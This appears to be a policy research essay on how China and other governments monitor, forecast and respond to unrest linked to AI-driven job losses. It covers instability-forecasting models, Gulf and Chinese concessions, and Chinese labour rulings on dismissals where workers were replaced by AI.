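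Item 18 extends the existing mechanism for large-scale unemployment to cover AI's risks to employment. Officials must prepare response plans and deal jointly with labour disputes linked to AI. Local governments will probably be responsible for AI job losses as they are for other mass layoffs, and will probably use the same tools to handle any protests. The General Office again did not say how many job losses would trigger a response.

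In a November 2026 commentary in China Education Daily, a Renmin University professor argued that early warnings about AI replacing large groups of workers matter greatly for social stability. The professor added that slowing job losses does not mean pausing AI.

Other Chinese researchers disagree about how urgent the danger is. In Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), the economist Cai Fang says AI's effect on employment is highly uncertain but wants institutions in place before people feel it. Wang Song, who teaches at the Communist Party's central school, regards "Engels' pause", the period of the Industrial Revolution when output grew much faster than wages, as a temporary phase. The Luddite and Swing attacks happened during that phase, so a temporary problem can still cause unrest.

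### What exists and what officials have only ordered

The Next Web concluded that the June plan "announces nothing that yet exists". This is fair for most of the AI measures but not for the older system, which already includes monitored firms, a layoff law and local procedures.

| Part of the system | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monthly reports from monitored firms | Established; Chongqing planned for 3,000 firms from 2016 |
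| Notice of layoffs of 20 people or 10 per cent of staff | Law in force, with no rule on batches |
| Comparison with phone, rail, social insurance and recruitment data | Ordered in 2019; extent of use unclear |
| Reserve funds for mass unemployment | Optional since 2019 |
| Guidance on assessing generative AI's effect on jobs | National standard; voluntary |
| AI employment risk assessment during official reviews | Ordered in October 2026; method not yet set |
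| Special survey of AI and employment | Ordered in October 2026 |
| AI job losses within the mass-unemployment mechanism | Ordered in October 2026; response plans to follow |
| Electricity and mobile payment data | Reported by Bloomberg; not in the published plan |

The government's general position has not changed since the opinion appeared. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, said it would strengthen monitoring and early warning of jobs lost to AI and adapt social security to changes in work, according to Yicai. Wang also described plans to expand the use of AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care.

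The assessments may become stricter over time. Sheehan compares them with China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, which began as a loosely enforced requirement in 2021 and became precise only in autumn 2025, after several rounds of regulations and standards. If the assessments develop at the same pace, firms will not face detailed rules until about 2029.

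## Forecasting unrest with statistical models and expert judgement

China's warning system monitors job losses as a sign of possible trouble. Elsewhere, governments and international bodies mostly try to forecast the unrest itself, and their best-known models make little use of unemployment. Some models estimate a country's risk a year or two ahead, while others predict protests in a particular city the following week. They do better than guesswork, but most of their warnings about rare events are false.

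### The Political Instability Task Force

The CIA funded the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers who study why states break down. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presented the group's model for identifying countries at risk of instability two years ahead.

They defined instability narrowly, as civil wars that kill at least 1,000 people, genocides, and "adverse regime changes", such as a sharp move from democracy towards authoritarian rule or the collapse of the central state. They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003 in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), so an episode began in only 1.9 per cent of country-years.

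To study such rare events, they borrowed a method that medical researchers use for heart attacks and cancers. They had usable data on 117 episodes, and matched each with three randomly chosen countries in the same region that had stayed stable. If an African country became unstable in 1969, they compared its position in 1967 with that of three stable African countries in the same year. They then looked for the variables that best separated the two groups, and found that four were enough:

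| Variable | Comparison | Odds of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 37 times higher |
| Conflict nearby | Four or more neighbours in armed conflict, against fewer | 22 times higher |
| Infant mortality | A country at the 75th percentile, against one at the 25th | 6.6 times higher |
| Discrimination | State-led discrimination against a minority, against none | 1.9 times higher |

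The first two figures are imprecise because few countries were in these positions. "Factionalism" means that rival blocs compete for power without compromise, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the database behind this variable defines factionalism partly by political violence, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence, the effect of regime type hardly changed.

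Unemployment is not among the four variables. Goldstone and colleagues tested many others, including the relative size of the young population, the share of adults with secondary or higher education, economic growth and inflation, but none improved the forecasts. Unemployment is also missing from their published selection of rejected variables, probably because few countries have comparable figures going back to the 1950s.

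This does not show that joblessness is harmless, because the model forecasts events much larger than demonstrations. The Liaoyang protests of 2002 would not have counted as instability. Nepal's 2025 uprising probably would not have either, although it forced out a prime minister.

### Why most alarms are false

The model correctly classified about 80 per cent of the countries that became unstable and 82 per cent of those that did not, but far fewer than 80 per cent of its warnings come true.

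Suppose there are 160 countries, each with a 5 per cent chance of serious unrest in a given year. Unrest will then occur in about eight of them. A model that correctly classifies 80 per cent of both the countries with unrest and the calm ones will flag about six of the eight, but also about 30 of the 152 calm countries. Only about one alarm in six will be correct.

If a is the model's accuracy for both kinds of country and b is the share of countries that have unrest, known as the base rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

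a × b ÷ (a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)).

With a base rate of 5 per cent, the model would have to be right 95 per cent of the time for even half of its alarms to be correct. With a base rate of 20 per cent, it would have to be right 80 per cent of the time.

Goldstone and colleagues also tested their model on nearly all the world's countries from 1995 to 2004, and treated the fifth of countries with the highest risk as predicted to become unstable. The base rate was only 1.7 per cent, so the share of correct alarms was even lower than in the example:

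| | Example, one year | Task force test, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries or country-years | 160 | 1,246 |
| Cases of unrest or instability | 8 | 21 |
| Alarms | about 37 | 251 |
| Correct alarms | about 6 | 18 |
| Cases missed | about 2 | 3 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 17% | 7% |

In the matched samples, by contrast, about 60 per cent of the alarms were correct, because the researchers had chosen one unstable case for every three stable ones. Always predicting calm would have been right for 98 per cent of the country-years in the test, compared with 81 per cent for the model, but would have missed all 21 cases of instability.

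The model is still useful for deciding which countries to study. A country with an alarm had a 7 per cent chance of instability two years later, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a country without one. That could justify assigning another analyst or reviewing aid to a country, steps that cost little if the alarm is false, but not evacuating an embassy.

A later re-test, *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power varied a great deal. It was highest in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used to check the model, and relatively poor in more recent years. One possible reason is that the check was not fully independent. Goldstone and colleagues recalculated the weight of each variable using only earlier data, but they had chosen the four variables after seeing data up to 2003.

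### Press reports and the IMF's forecasts

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) studies smaller and more frequent events. *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports* (Barrett, Appendino and colleagues, 2020) describes an index of unrest that IMF economists built from newspaper and other media reports. The index covers 130 countries monthly, with almost no delay. One version gives the share of a country's news articles that are about unrest, and another counts major events, which the economists identify from sudden jumps in coverage. They checked these jumps against independent timelines of four regional waves of unrest and found a close match.

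The index measures past unrest and is not a forecast. Barrett and colleagues found that a major event was followed by more unrest in the same country over the next six months, but that recent unrest predicted future unrest no better than the country's long-run average. A forecast based only on how often a country has had unrest is therefore hard to improve on.

The index also depends on press reports, so it is least reliable where governments censor the press most. The IMF's *Reported Social Unrest Index (RSUI)* page notes that some media sources confuse China with Hong Kong. Barrett (2024), in *Reported Social Unrest Index*, reports that unrest worldwide was broadly stable in the year after June 2023, with major events concentrated in Europe and sub-Saharan Africa.

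In *Forecasting Social Unrest* (2021), two other IMF economists, Chris Redl and Sandile Hlatshwayo, tried to forecast unrest a year ahead. They trained a machine-learning model on more than 340 indicators of the economy, politics and living standards in 125 countries from 1996 to 2020. The model was right about two thirds of the time. This is lower than the task force's 80 per cent, but the figures are not directly comparable because the models predict different events and use different lead times.

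Redl and Hlatshwayo used Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the indicators according to how much each one changed it. The main drivers they name are existing unrest, food price inflation and the spread of mobile phones, not unemployment. This is weak evidence against a link between jobs and unrest, because Shapley values describe how the model made its predictions, not what caused people to protest. If unemployment tends to be high in countries that already have unrest, its predictive value may be attributed to past unrest. Food prices are also more useful than unemployment for predicting when unrest will come, because they can double within a year.

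### EMBERS and protests that people announce

EMBERS, a system built by Virginia Tech and its partners, made much more specific forecasts. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded it. From November 2012, EMBERS automatically issued warnings about ten Latin American countries. Its sources, described in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014), included tweets, blogs, news, Facebook event pages, exchange rates and the number of people using Tor, software that hides a person's identity online.

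Each warning gave a date, a city, the group that would protest and the reason, such as "Employment & Wages". For example, EMBERS used an article from 17 February 2014 to forecast a violent protest by business people in Caracas the next day over economic policy.

Analysts at MITRE, a separate organisation, compiled a list of actual protests from newspapers and scored the warnings against it. A warning could earn up to one point each for the date, place, type of protest and group. The date score fell by a seventh of a point for each day of error. If EMBERS predicted the right city, group and grievance but missed the date by two days and wrongly predicted a peaceful protest, it earned 0.71 for the date and 0.67 for the type, for a total of about 3.4 points out of 4.

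*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that this was also the system's average score after three years. By then, 87 per cent of its warnings matched a protest, and it had warned of 79 per cent of the protests on MITRE's list. The average lead time was 9.8 days, but MITRE measured this to the newspaper report rather than to the protest itself, so the real notice was shorter.

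EMBERS raised far fewer false alarms than the task force's model, largely because protests are common. The ten countries had hundreds every month, and under the looser scoring rule a warning could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date. A fairer test compares EMBERS with a simple rule that assumes protests will continue at the rate of the past three months. EMBERS beat this rule by about 0.4 points out of 4, and by about 1 point when the protest also had to be within 300 kilometres of the predicted city.

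Much of EMBERS's success came from finding announcements of planned protests. One of its five models searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" next to a future date, and produced about 68 per cent of the warnings during Brazil's mass protests of June 2013. Unions, parties and student groups have to publicise a march if they want thousands of people to come. News and blogs gave earlier notice than social media, while social media helped EMBERS detect more of the protests.

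EMBERS missed the start of the Brazilian protests, however. They began over a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais and soon expanded to corruption, overspending and police brutality. EMBERS then forecast their growth and spread to other cities well. Problems with reading dates contributed to other misses. In December 2014, EMBERS underestimated a day of protest in Mexico partly because people had written the date as a hashtag, #1Dmx, which the software could not read. In March 2015, it failed to predict how large Brazil's protests would become, after its developers had adapted a date-reading program to Portuguese by translating the Spanish rules.

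Muthiah and colleagues sort protests by whether forecasters know the cause and the timing. When they know both, as with an announced march, forecasting is fairly easy. They may also know the timing because some groups protest on the same day every week. The hardest common case is long-standing anger with a known cause but no known date, which a video of police violence or a sudden change of policy can turn into mass protest. Most such events do not start a protest, so the forecaster has to know which ones will.

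On this view, joblessness is usually the known cause. An EMBERS-like system might have picked up the calls for Morocco's demonstrations in September 2025, because the organisers named cities and dates online in advance. It would have had little information to use in Nepal three weeks earlier, where the first deaths came only four days after the ban on social media.

Governments could also misuse this kind of forecast, since police can use a warning that names a city, a date and a group to decide where to go. Muthiah and colleagues accept this, but argue that forecasts can let a government settle a grievance before people march. They also suggest that better information about public anger might persuade some dictators to negotiate a move to democracy. The Bulgarian case gives limited support for this, because the country's communist rulers knew how unpopular they were and lost power anyway.

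### What official assessments and expert surveys say about AI and jobs

Governments also ask specialists for their judgement, which can account for factors that no dataset covers. Recent expert assessments discuss AI at length, but mostly not as a cause of unemployment and disorder.

The latest annual threat assessment from the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), published in March, concentrates on the most direct and serious threats to the United States, mainly over the following year. Unrest in another country therefore matters chiefly if it could harm American interests. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the assessment gives AI much more space than in the previous two years, treating it as a tool of war, a source of economic strength and a field in which China is the strongest rival. The article criticises the assessment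 for leaving out disinformation and the use of AI by autocrats, and does not mention any coverage of jobs.

*ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026), a summary of the assessment, also does not mention jobs. It lists drug cartels, migration and terrorism as the main concerns inside the United States. According to Defense One, the 2024 assessment had noted that AI could bring economic disruption as well as benefits.

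Britain's *National Risk Register*, the public version of a classified assessment, is meant to help emergency services and businesses prepare. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, estimate how likely it is and score the harm it would do. For public disorder, the worst case is serious disorder in one or more cities over several days. This suits planners, because the number of police officers needed does not depend much on why people are rioting, but it gives little help in deciding whether unemployment is making riots more likely.

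The 2023 edition treated AI separately, as a "chronic" risk that builds up over time. Its examples of harm included an increase in false information and a loss of economic competitiveness, but not job losses.

The World Economic Forum came closest to linking AI with jobs and social trouble. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, it asked more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and other organisations to rate the severity of global risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. The Forum linked this result to concerns about labour markets, society and security. The category covers all three, so the ranking does not show how many experts were thinking about jobs.

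The survey is a poor basis for a forecast because respondents rated how severe a risk would be, not how probable it was, and nobody can check a ranking against events as MITRE checked EMBERS. It does show that experts who worry about AI expect most of the harm to come after 2028. Official assessments that look one year ahead would miss such a danger until it was close.

### Why the 2011 uprisings came as a surprise

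On 25 January 2011, the first day of mass protests in Egypt, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told reporters that "our assessment is that the Egyptian government is stable". President Mubarak resigned 17 days later. He had ruled for almost 30 years and had survived earlier protests, so a forecaster who relied on his record would also have judged his government stable.

The task force's model could not have done much better. Under its definitions, a transition to democracy in which fewer than 1,000 people die is not instability, so the fall of the Tunisian and Egyptian presidents in early 2011 would not have counted. Libya and Syria, where the uprisings turned into civil wars, would have counted, but both fitted the model's description of a full autocracy, the type of regime with the lowest estimated odds of instability. However, *The Future is a Moving Target* found that the Arab uprisings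 do not fully explain the model's weaker results in recent years.

Timing was harder to forecast. Tunisia's president fled four weeks after a street vendor set himself on fire, and models that use annual data cannot detect changes over such a short period. Private anger was also hard to observe, as both the threshold model and the dictator's dilemma predict.

Youth unemployment would not have revealed the date either, since in Tunisia it had been around 30 per cent for years before the uprising. If a forecaster raises an alarm every year that a country's rate exceeds 25 per cent, and the country stays above that level for ten years and has one uprising, nine of the ten alarms will be false. The forecaster will have no way of knowing in advance which one is correct. High youth unemployment may still help to identify countries where an uprising is possible, and Campante and Chor used it with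 schooling for this purpose.

Changes in unemployment should predict when protests happen better than the level of unemployment does, given the European finding that people protest more after recent losses. But most governments publish the figures weeks or months late, and even a sharp rise is little help in predicting protest in any one place. During China's export slowdown, for example, a forecaster could have predicted more strikes across the country but not in which cities, because even large export losses added few strikes to any one prefecture.

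## How governments respond to the risk of unrest among the jobless

Governments can rarely predict which city will see protests or when, so many try to reduce the risk everywhere. Most governments combine concessions, meaning money, jobs or policy changes, with repression, such as arrests and censorship. Concessions discourage people from joining protests by reducing their grievances or giving them wages to lose, while repression does so by raising the chance and severity of punishment.

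### When a concession is enough

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson developed a well-known theory of when rulers have to make concessions. Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, sets out a simple version. A rich elite governs and receives a share θ of the country's income, and the poor majority can revolt. A revolt always succeeds and leaves the rich with nothing, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy. The poor receive a share 1 − θ of the original income if they do nothing, and 1 − μ if they revolt, so they gain by revolting if

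θ > μ.

Suppose total income is 100 and the rich take 45, leaving 55 for the poor. If a revolt would destroy 40, the poor would share the remaining 60, so they would gain by revolting. If it would destroy 50, they would be left with 50, so they would lose by revolting and the rich can keep their 45.

In the first case the rich could prevent a revolt by paying the poor 5 a year, provided the poor believed that the payments would continue. They have reason to doubt it. In most years people cannot organise, so the rich face no threat and have no reason to pay. The poor therefore expect money only in years when they are dangerous, and need more in those years to make up for the others. If each future year has a probability q of bringing a new threat, and the poor value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, the payment x must satisfy

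55 + x × (1 − 0.9 × (1 − q)) ≥ 60.

The expression in brackets converts an irregular payment into the steady yearly income that would be worth the same. Ignoring the cost of collecting taxes, the rich have to pay these amounts:

| How often the poor can threaten a revolt | Payment needed in each year of threat |
|---|---|
| Every year | 5 |
| One year in two, on average | 9.1 |
| One year in ten | 26.3 |
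| One year in a hundred | 45.9, more than the rich have |

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that a rare threat of revolt is harder to buy off than a frequent one, because the rich pay only when they are threatened. When the threat is rare, the elite may have to extend the vote, since voters can tax the rich in calm years too. They also expect revolts mainly in recessions, when people have less income to lose from the disruption. In a variant where the rich fear that a broken promise will bring a revolt at the next opportunity, they also pay something in calm years, but there is still a limit to what they can credibly promise.

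The model treats the poor as a single person, so it leaves out the fact that each poor person would rather let others take the risk of revolting. It can show when the whole group would gain from a revolt, but not whether anyone will start one. In the simple version, the rich also have no police.

In another paper, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that small concessions can make matters worse, because people take them as a sign of weakness and demand more. The elite may then have to choose between repression and full democracy. Payments in Russia and China support the first part of this argument, since they gave other people a reason to block roads or threaten to petition. But neither government had to choose between repression and full democracy, perhaps because each dealt with one town or factory at a time.

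### The Gulf states in 2011

In early 2011, as the Arab uprisings spread, the Gulf monarchies spent heavily to try to prevent unrest at home. Knowledge at Wharton cites a bank's estimate of about $150 billion in social spending in the region after the unrest began. The German civic education agency bpb puts the figure for Saudi Arabia alone at $129 billion.

Saudi Arabia announced its first spending package, worth $10.7 billion, days after President Mubarak fell in Egypt. According to Arab News, later decrees included 60,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry, 250 billion riyals (about $67 billion) for 500,000 homes, and 2,000 riyals (about $530) a month for the unemployed. The National reported that within about two years some 750,000 jobseekers were receiving roughly this amount, for a maximum of one year. At that rate the benefit cost about 18 billion riyals ($4.8 billion) a year, a small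 part of the total spending announced.

Much of the other money went to people who already had jobs. Government employees received a 15 per cent pay rise and a bonus of two months' salary. Carnegie Endowment (2013) estimates that they make up about 80 per cent of Saudi nationals, presumably of those in work. Saudis in private firms complained, and Prince Al Waleed bin Talal, a leading businessman, matched the king's bonus for his own staff.

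Protesters in Oman demanded jobs as well as political reform. After they clashed with police, Sultan Qaboos ordered the hiring of 50,000 citizens, according to International Business Times. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and free staple foods for more than a year. Jordan and Morocco, which have little oil, relied more on constitutional changes, much as the model suggests governments would if they could not promise enough money.

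No Gulf monarchy fell, but money was not the only reason. Senior Saudi clerics declared protests un-Islamic before a planned "day of rage" on 11 March 2011, and people stayed off the streets. By April the authorities had arrested more than 160 dissidents, according to Human Rights Watch figures in The Arab American News' *Saudi Arabia is leading a counter-revolution*. Because the spending, the religious ruling and the arrests came within weeks of one another, nobody can say how much the spending helped to prevent unrest.

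Kuwait's experience suggests that handouts do little to resolve political complaints. The government followed its cash grant with a 25 per cent pay rise for public employees in March 2012, but large protests for political reform peaked late that year. The New Republic cites an estimate of 100,000 people at the largest rally, in a country of 1.4 million citizens. The model would also predict that a single grant has little lasting effect, since people cannot count on another. Government jobs are a more believable promise because they are hard for rulers to take back.

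Public jobs also make private work less attractive. The IMF warned that higher public pay and generous unemployment benefits gave Gulf nationals a "disincentive" to look for private work. Private-sector employment in Oman fell by 4 per cent, to 170,000, during nine months of 2011, according to Al-Bab's *The Gulf's golden handcuffs* (2013). The fall may have had other causes, but people had good reason to leave private firms when the state was hiring 50,000 people.

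The business publication MEED called Saudi public-sector hiring a short-term fix because it did not prepare young people for other work. The spending also depended on oil. MEED's *Spending increases oil shock risks for Saudi Arabia* reported that the economist Steffen Hertog had calculated that, if spending kept growing, by 2015 the country might need oil at $120 to $130 a barrel to balance its budget. Oil averaged about $52 that year.

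### Payments and arrests in China

Chinese officials make most of their payments after a protest has begun, and to the people taking part. *State & Social Protest* (Lee, 2014) describes how leaders used to order economic concessions from above, whereas local officials and protesters now bargain over them.

Bargaining depends on both sides respecting limits. The sociologist Yao Li (2019) studied 1,418 protests in China and found that the state allows some space for protest and that most protesters stay within it. The workers can therefore get some of their money, and the officials can avoid a larger incident. The same limits help explain why concessions have not led to the escalating demands that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Workers who ask one employer for unpaid wages have little to gain from a wider campaign and face a much greater risk if they join one.

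This system is cheap when protests are small and the debts are clear. It offers nothing to graduates who have never had a job, and it ends once people are paid, even if they are still out of work. Research on "silent anger" among petitioners suggests that paying one group can also leave resentment.

Officials have sometimes paid laid-off workers before any protest. Between 2016 and 2020 China's central government committed 100 billion yuan to support an estimated 1.3 million laid-off coal workers, according to Stephen G. in *China on AI Job Loss*. This was about 77,000 yuan each, and Beijing expected local governments to add similar sums. In Wuhai, a mining city in Inner Mongolia, the money paid for early retirement, severance and overdue wages, while the city attracted chemical plants. By 2020 the chemical industry employed more people there than coal mining, and there were no reports of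 petitions. Local officials have reason to hide petitions, but the new jobs suggest the programme did more than delay the problem.

The same approach would be much harder to use for jobs lost to AI. At 77,000 yuan each, supporting ten million displaced workers would cost 770 billion yuan before any local contribution. Coal workers also lived in a few known places and worked for employers the state controlled, while clerks and customer-service staff work almost everywhere. Stephen G. adds that local governments now have far less money to attract new industries, and that nobody is sure which industries those would be.

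Chinese authorities combine payments with arrests, often paying ordinary protesters and jailing their leaders, as they did in Liaoyang. Arresting a few organisers costs much less than raising thousands of people's incomes, and police can now use facial recognition to find them. Arrests work best when a protest depends on a few known leaders. They are less effective against a crowd that gathers through an anonymous online group, as in Morocco in 2025, and severely violent repression can draw in people who were not part of the original dispute, as it did in Bangladesh. Arrests also remove the people with whom officials could otherwise negotiate, and they do not reduce unemployment.

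### Managing what people hear about jobs

Governments can also try to hide how many people are out of work, because people who see that a problem is widespread are more likely to blame the government for it. China suspended publication of its youth unemployment figures in 2023, and in 2026 its officials worried about the public's fear of AI as well as AI itself.

State media have tried to calm that fear. Sheehan describes an article in *Science and Technology Daily* that argued anxiety about technology must be "controllable". It called on companies not to exaggerate what AI can do, and on online platforms to stop telling people they will fall behind without it. In March 2026 a *People's Daily* commentary explained why AI was not taking people's "rice bowls", or livelihoods.

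The *People's Daily* has also praised new kinds of work, including data labelling, AI video production and the training of industrial robots (Farquharson, 2026, *China's AI Jobs Problem*). Some people on Chinese social media say these jobs are repetitive and badly paid, and that employers do not value the certificates that come with them. The state also gives grants for short AI-made dramas, but that market already has too many producers, and audiences are turning against it.

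Reassuring publicity about jobs costs little and may prevent panic where reports exaggerate the danger, but it is unlikely to persuade a graduate whose classmates are all unemployed. Deleting online complaints may make it harder for jobless people to find one another. If people then stop posting complaints, however, it also worsens the dictator's dilemma, in which repression makes it harder for rulers to learn what the public thinks.

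### State jobs and further study for graduates

A record 12.7 million students were due to graduate in China in 2026, 480,000 more than the year before. On 30 April, a State Council group approved an employment plan under which state-owned firms must recruit more of them. *Action plan unveiled to stabilize employment* (Li, 2026) reports that campus recruitment should rise by more than five percentage points from the previous year, which presumably means by more than 5 per cent.

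Much of a 5 per cent increase in state firms' graduate hiring would only keep pace with the number of graduates, which rose by almost 4 per cent. If the firms had hired one million graduates in 2025, the increase would add 50,000 posts, about a tenth of the growth in the number of graduates. Some regions go further and require at least half of state firms' new hires to be recent graduates. This helps young people, but unless the firms also hire more people in total, it leaves fewer jobs for older applicants, including those whom AI has displaced.

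Jobs created through government measures may not last. Stephen G. quotes a social media user who said their company had to hire hundreds of graduates a year it didn't need, and that all but a few left or were dismissed within a year. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but a group of economists found a similar pattern in 2023. Employment was higher at firms when they received government subsidies, but the gain reversed a year later.

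A graduate who loses a subsidised job after a year may be angrier than one who never had such a job, since recent losses tend to mobilise people. But the graduate who had the job gains a year's pay and some of the experience employers ask for.

Helen Qiao, an economist at Bank of America, expects Chinese state firms to protect graduates from AI more than American employers will. Stephen G. doubts that the public sector can afford it. Some local civil servants used to be able to count on six months' wages a year and hope for eight, but now they can count on three and hope for six. A government that cannot pay its current staff on time has little money to hire more, and unpaid teachers and doctors may themselves protest.

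Further study is another way to keep graduates off the job market. The State Council's October 2026 opinion calls for schools and universities to expand AI courses at an exceptional pace. Because China's youth unemployment rate excludes students, it falls immediately when graduates who would otherwise be jobless enrol in another degree. They return to the job market two or three years later with higher expectations. The extra study helps if suitable jobs exist by then, but if they do not, Campante and Chor's research suggests that it may have increased the number of people likely to protest.

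### Pressure on firms and rulings on AI dismissals

Since 2024 the Chinese authorities have also pressed companies to slow the replacement of workers. According to Scanlon's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026), the authorities stopped approving new vehicles and new cities for several months after Wuhan's taxi drivers objected to robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu. A person in the industry told Scanlon that Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, had limited its delivery vehicles because of government pressure to protect its couriers.

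In 2025 China's largest employers left a vice premier "shaken" by warning him what AI might do to their workforces, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Semafor. The government later warned companies not to cut jobs because of AI. Such informal pressure costs the state nothing directly, but it works best on large firms that need official approval and can hardly reach thousands of small companies that buy AI subscriptions.

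Workers have also won legal cases. On 26 December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau published the case of a map data collector named Liu, whose employer had replaced the post with AI. The law lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes it impossible to carry out. The arbitrators held that such a change has to be unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control, whereas this company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive. They ordered the company to pay 791,815 yuan, about $114,000. The bureau added that employers should first consider changing the contract, retraining the worker or offering another post.

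A court in Hangzhou, a centre of the AI industry, reached a similar conclusion in a case it published on 28 April 2026. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that a worker named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of AI models, until the models took over the work. The company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan. When Zhou refused, it ended the contract and offered 311,695 yuan.

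Zhou won at arbitration, and the company lost both its lawsuit and its appeal. The appeal court held that a "major change" normally means something like a merger or relocation, and that an alternative job with 40 per cent less pay was not a reasonable offer. Pak (2026), in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, reports similar disputes in several other cities.

Both rulings concerned individual dismissals, and major technical innovation is still a valid ground for a mass layoff. The law is therefore narrower than Caixin Global (2026) suggested when it presented the rulings as meaning that companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them with AI. A company that openly dismisses 90 people and reports its plan may have a better legal case than one that dismisses a single person. This gives firms some reason to use the mass-layoff procedure, which warns the government.

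The rulings do not bind other courts. Chinese courts and arbitrators use published "model cases" mainly as guidance, though Scanlon compares Beijing's to precedent in American law. A Beijing lawyer told Stephen G. that the decision would be a reference in the city and could influence other provinces.

A company may dismiss a worker even if it expects to lose the case. Chinese law sets compensation for unlawful dismissal at twice the normal severance. If Zhou's employer had to pay double the 311,695 yuan it offered, the total would equal about 25 months of Zhou's salary. An AI system that did the job for three years could still save the company money, depending on its price. Some workers will also never bring a claim, because they fear that an arbitration record will put off future employers. Sheehan at first doubted that the courts could protect many workers, but a friend told him that Chinese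 workers often bring such claims and win.

Sheehan guesses that the authorities want the rulings to delay the problem and do not expect them to solve it permanently. That seems right, and a delay is useful if workers can retrain or retire in the meantime. But businesses also want to cut costs. Pak points to squeezed profits, a sluggish economy and higher costs caused by the Iran war.

### Quiet job cuts

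Companies can cut staff without a dismissal that a worker could challenge. Stephen G. names three common methods: leaving posts empty when people resign, hiring on short contracts and letting them expire, and using agency workers, whom another company employs.

A firm that wants to replace 90 customer-service staff could stop hiring. If a third of the staff resign each year, 60 will remain after one year and 40 after two. The firm will have removed more than half the posts without dismissing anyone or telling the labour office. It could cut agency staff even faster by reducing its order to the agency.

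Small, unannounced job cuts are probably less likely to cause protest than a factory closure, because the workers leave at different times, often do not know of one another, and may have received some money. The government faces less unrest but loses an early warning of discontent, which can then build up unnoticed.

Much of the harm falls on young people. In the example, the firm does not open 50 jobs that would once have gone to new staff, and rulings on dismissals cannot help people it never hired. Strict rulings might make this worse, because employers who find it hard to dismiss staff have a reason to hire fewer people or to offer new recruits only short contracts.

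### Who would pay for retraining and welfare

*China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes the aim of the October 2026 opinion as moving policy away from reacting to layoffs after they happen. But according to Caixin's summary, the opinion does not specify who will pay for the buffer periods, the retraining or any income support.

Many of the Chinese economists whose work Farquharson reviewed fear a vicious circle in which displaced workers spend less, companies sell less, and the companies then replace more workers to cut costs. They disagree about whether AI will create enough jobs in the long run, but nearly all expect it to harm employment in the near term. Retraining alone cannot break this circle, because it does not create jobs.

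Under one proposal, the state, employers and workers would all pay into a "skills account" to fund retraining. This would reach people with steady employers more easily than delivery riders or graduates without a first job. Lü Guoquan of the state trade union federation has pointed to practices in Spain, South Korea and Japan that China could copy. They include a rule against replacing more than 30 per cent of the workers in one position, a duty to spend part of the savings from automation on training, and an extra tax of between 0.5 and 3 per cent to fund unemployment benefits. Each would make companies that gain from AI bear more of the cost, at a time when many of them are short of profit.

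Some economists see gig work as a safety net until new jobs appear, while others fear that people will settle permanently into worse-paid work. As more people depend on gig work, the state has to fund more social insurance, because many gig workers have no employer who contributes.

Most proposals to fund wider insurance rely on value-added tax, which already provides much of the government's revenue. This tax falls on consumption, so raising it could weaken the demand that the economists want to strengthen. Some have discussed a "robot tax" on monopoly profits from AI, but cautiously, because it could discourage firms from modernising. One economist warned that social security reforms might take 10 to 20 years, by which time falling prices and weak demand could have become entrenched.

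Xi Jinping also warned against "welfarism", which he said breeds idleness, in a 2021 speech and a 2022 article in the party journal *Seeking Truth*. He criticised Latin American countries where he believed benefits had produced lazy people living on unearned income. Sheehan notes that Xi objects partly to governments promising more than they can afford, but thinks his objection is also ideological.

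Whatever the ideological objections, money is not the main obstacle to China paying jobless graduates a modest benefit. Paying two million of them 1,500 yuan a month for a year would cost 36 billion yuan, while the unemployment insurance fund spent 88.1 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026 alone. Graduates normally cannot claim from that fund because they have not paid into it. Replacing the wages of tens of millions of people would cost far more, and economists' doubts about funding carry more weight there.

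Some prominent advisers want to go further than Xi has so far allowed. Liu Qingfeng, who heads the AI company iFlytek and sits in the national legislature, has proposed AI-specific unemployment insurance and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. In February 2026 the labour economist Cai Fang argued that AI would increasingly replace all human jobs. He called for more social spending and urged the government to consider a universal basic income and subsidies for work that people value for its own sake, such as the performing arts and bookshops. Scanlon sees the spread of such ideas into mainstream debate as a sign that officials now regard displacement by AI as a structural problem. The government's measures so far still rely mainly on training, job creation and pressure on employers.

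## What AI has done so far to young people's jobs, and the protests it has provoked

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States or Denmark, two countries where economists can study detailed employment records. But employment of young people has fallen in several of the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused. A 2024 dispute over taxi drivers' income in the Chinese city of Wuhan made officials take the danger more seriously, though it was not about jobless graduates.

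### Which young people have exposed jobs

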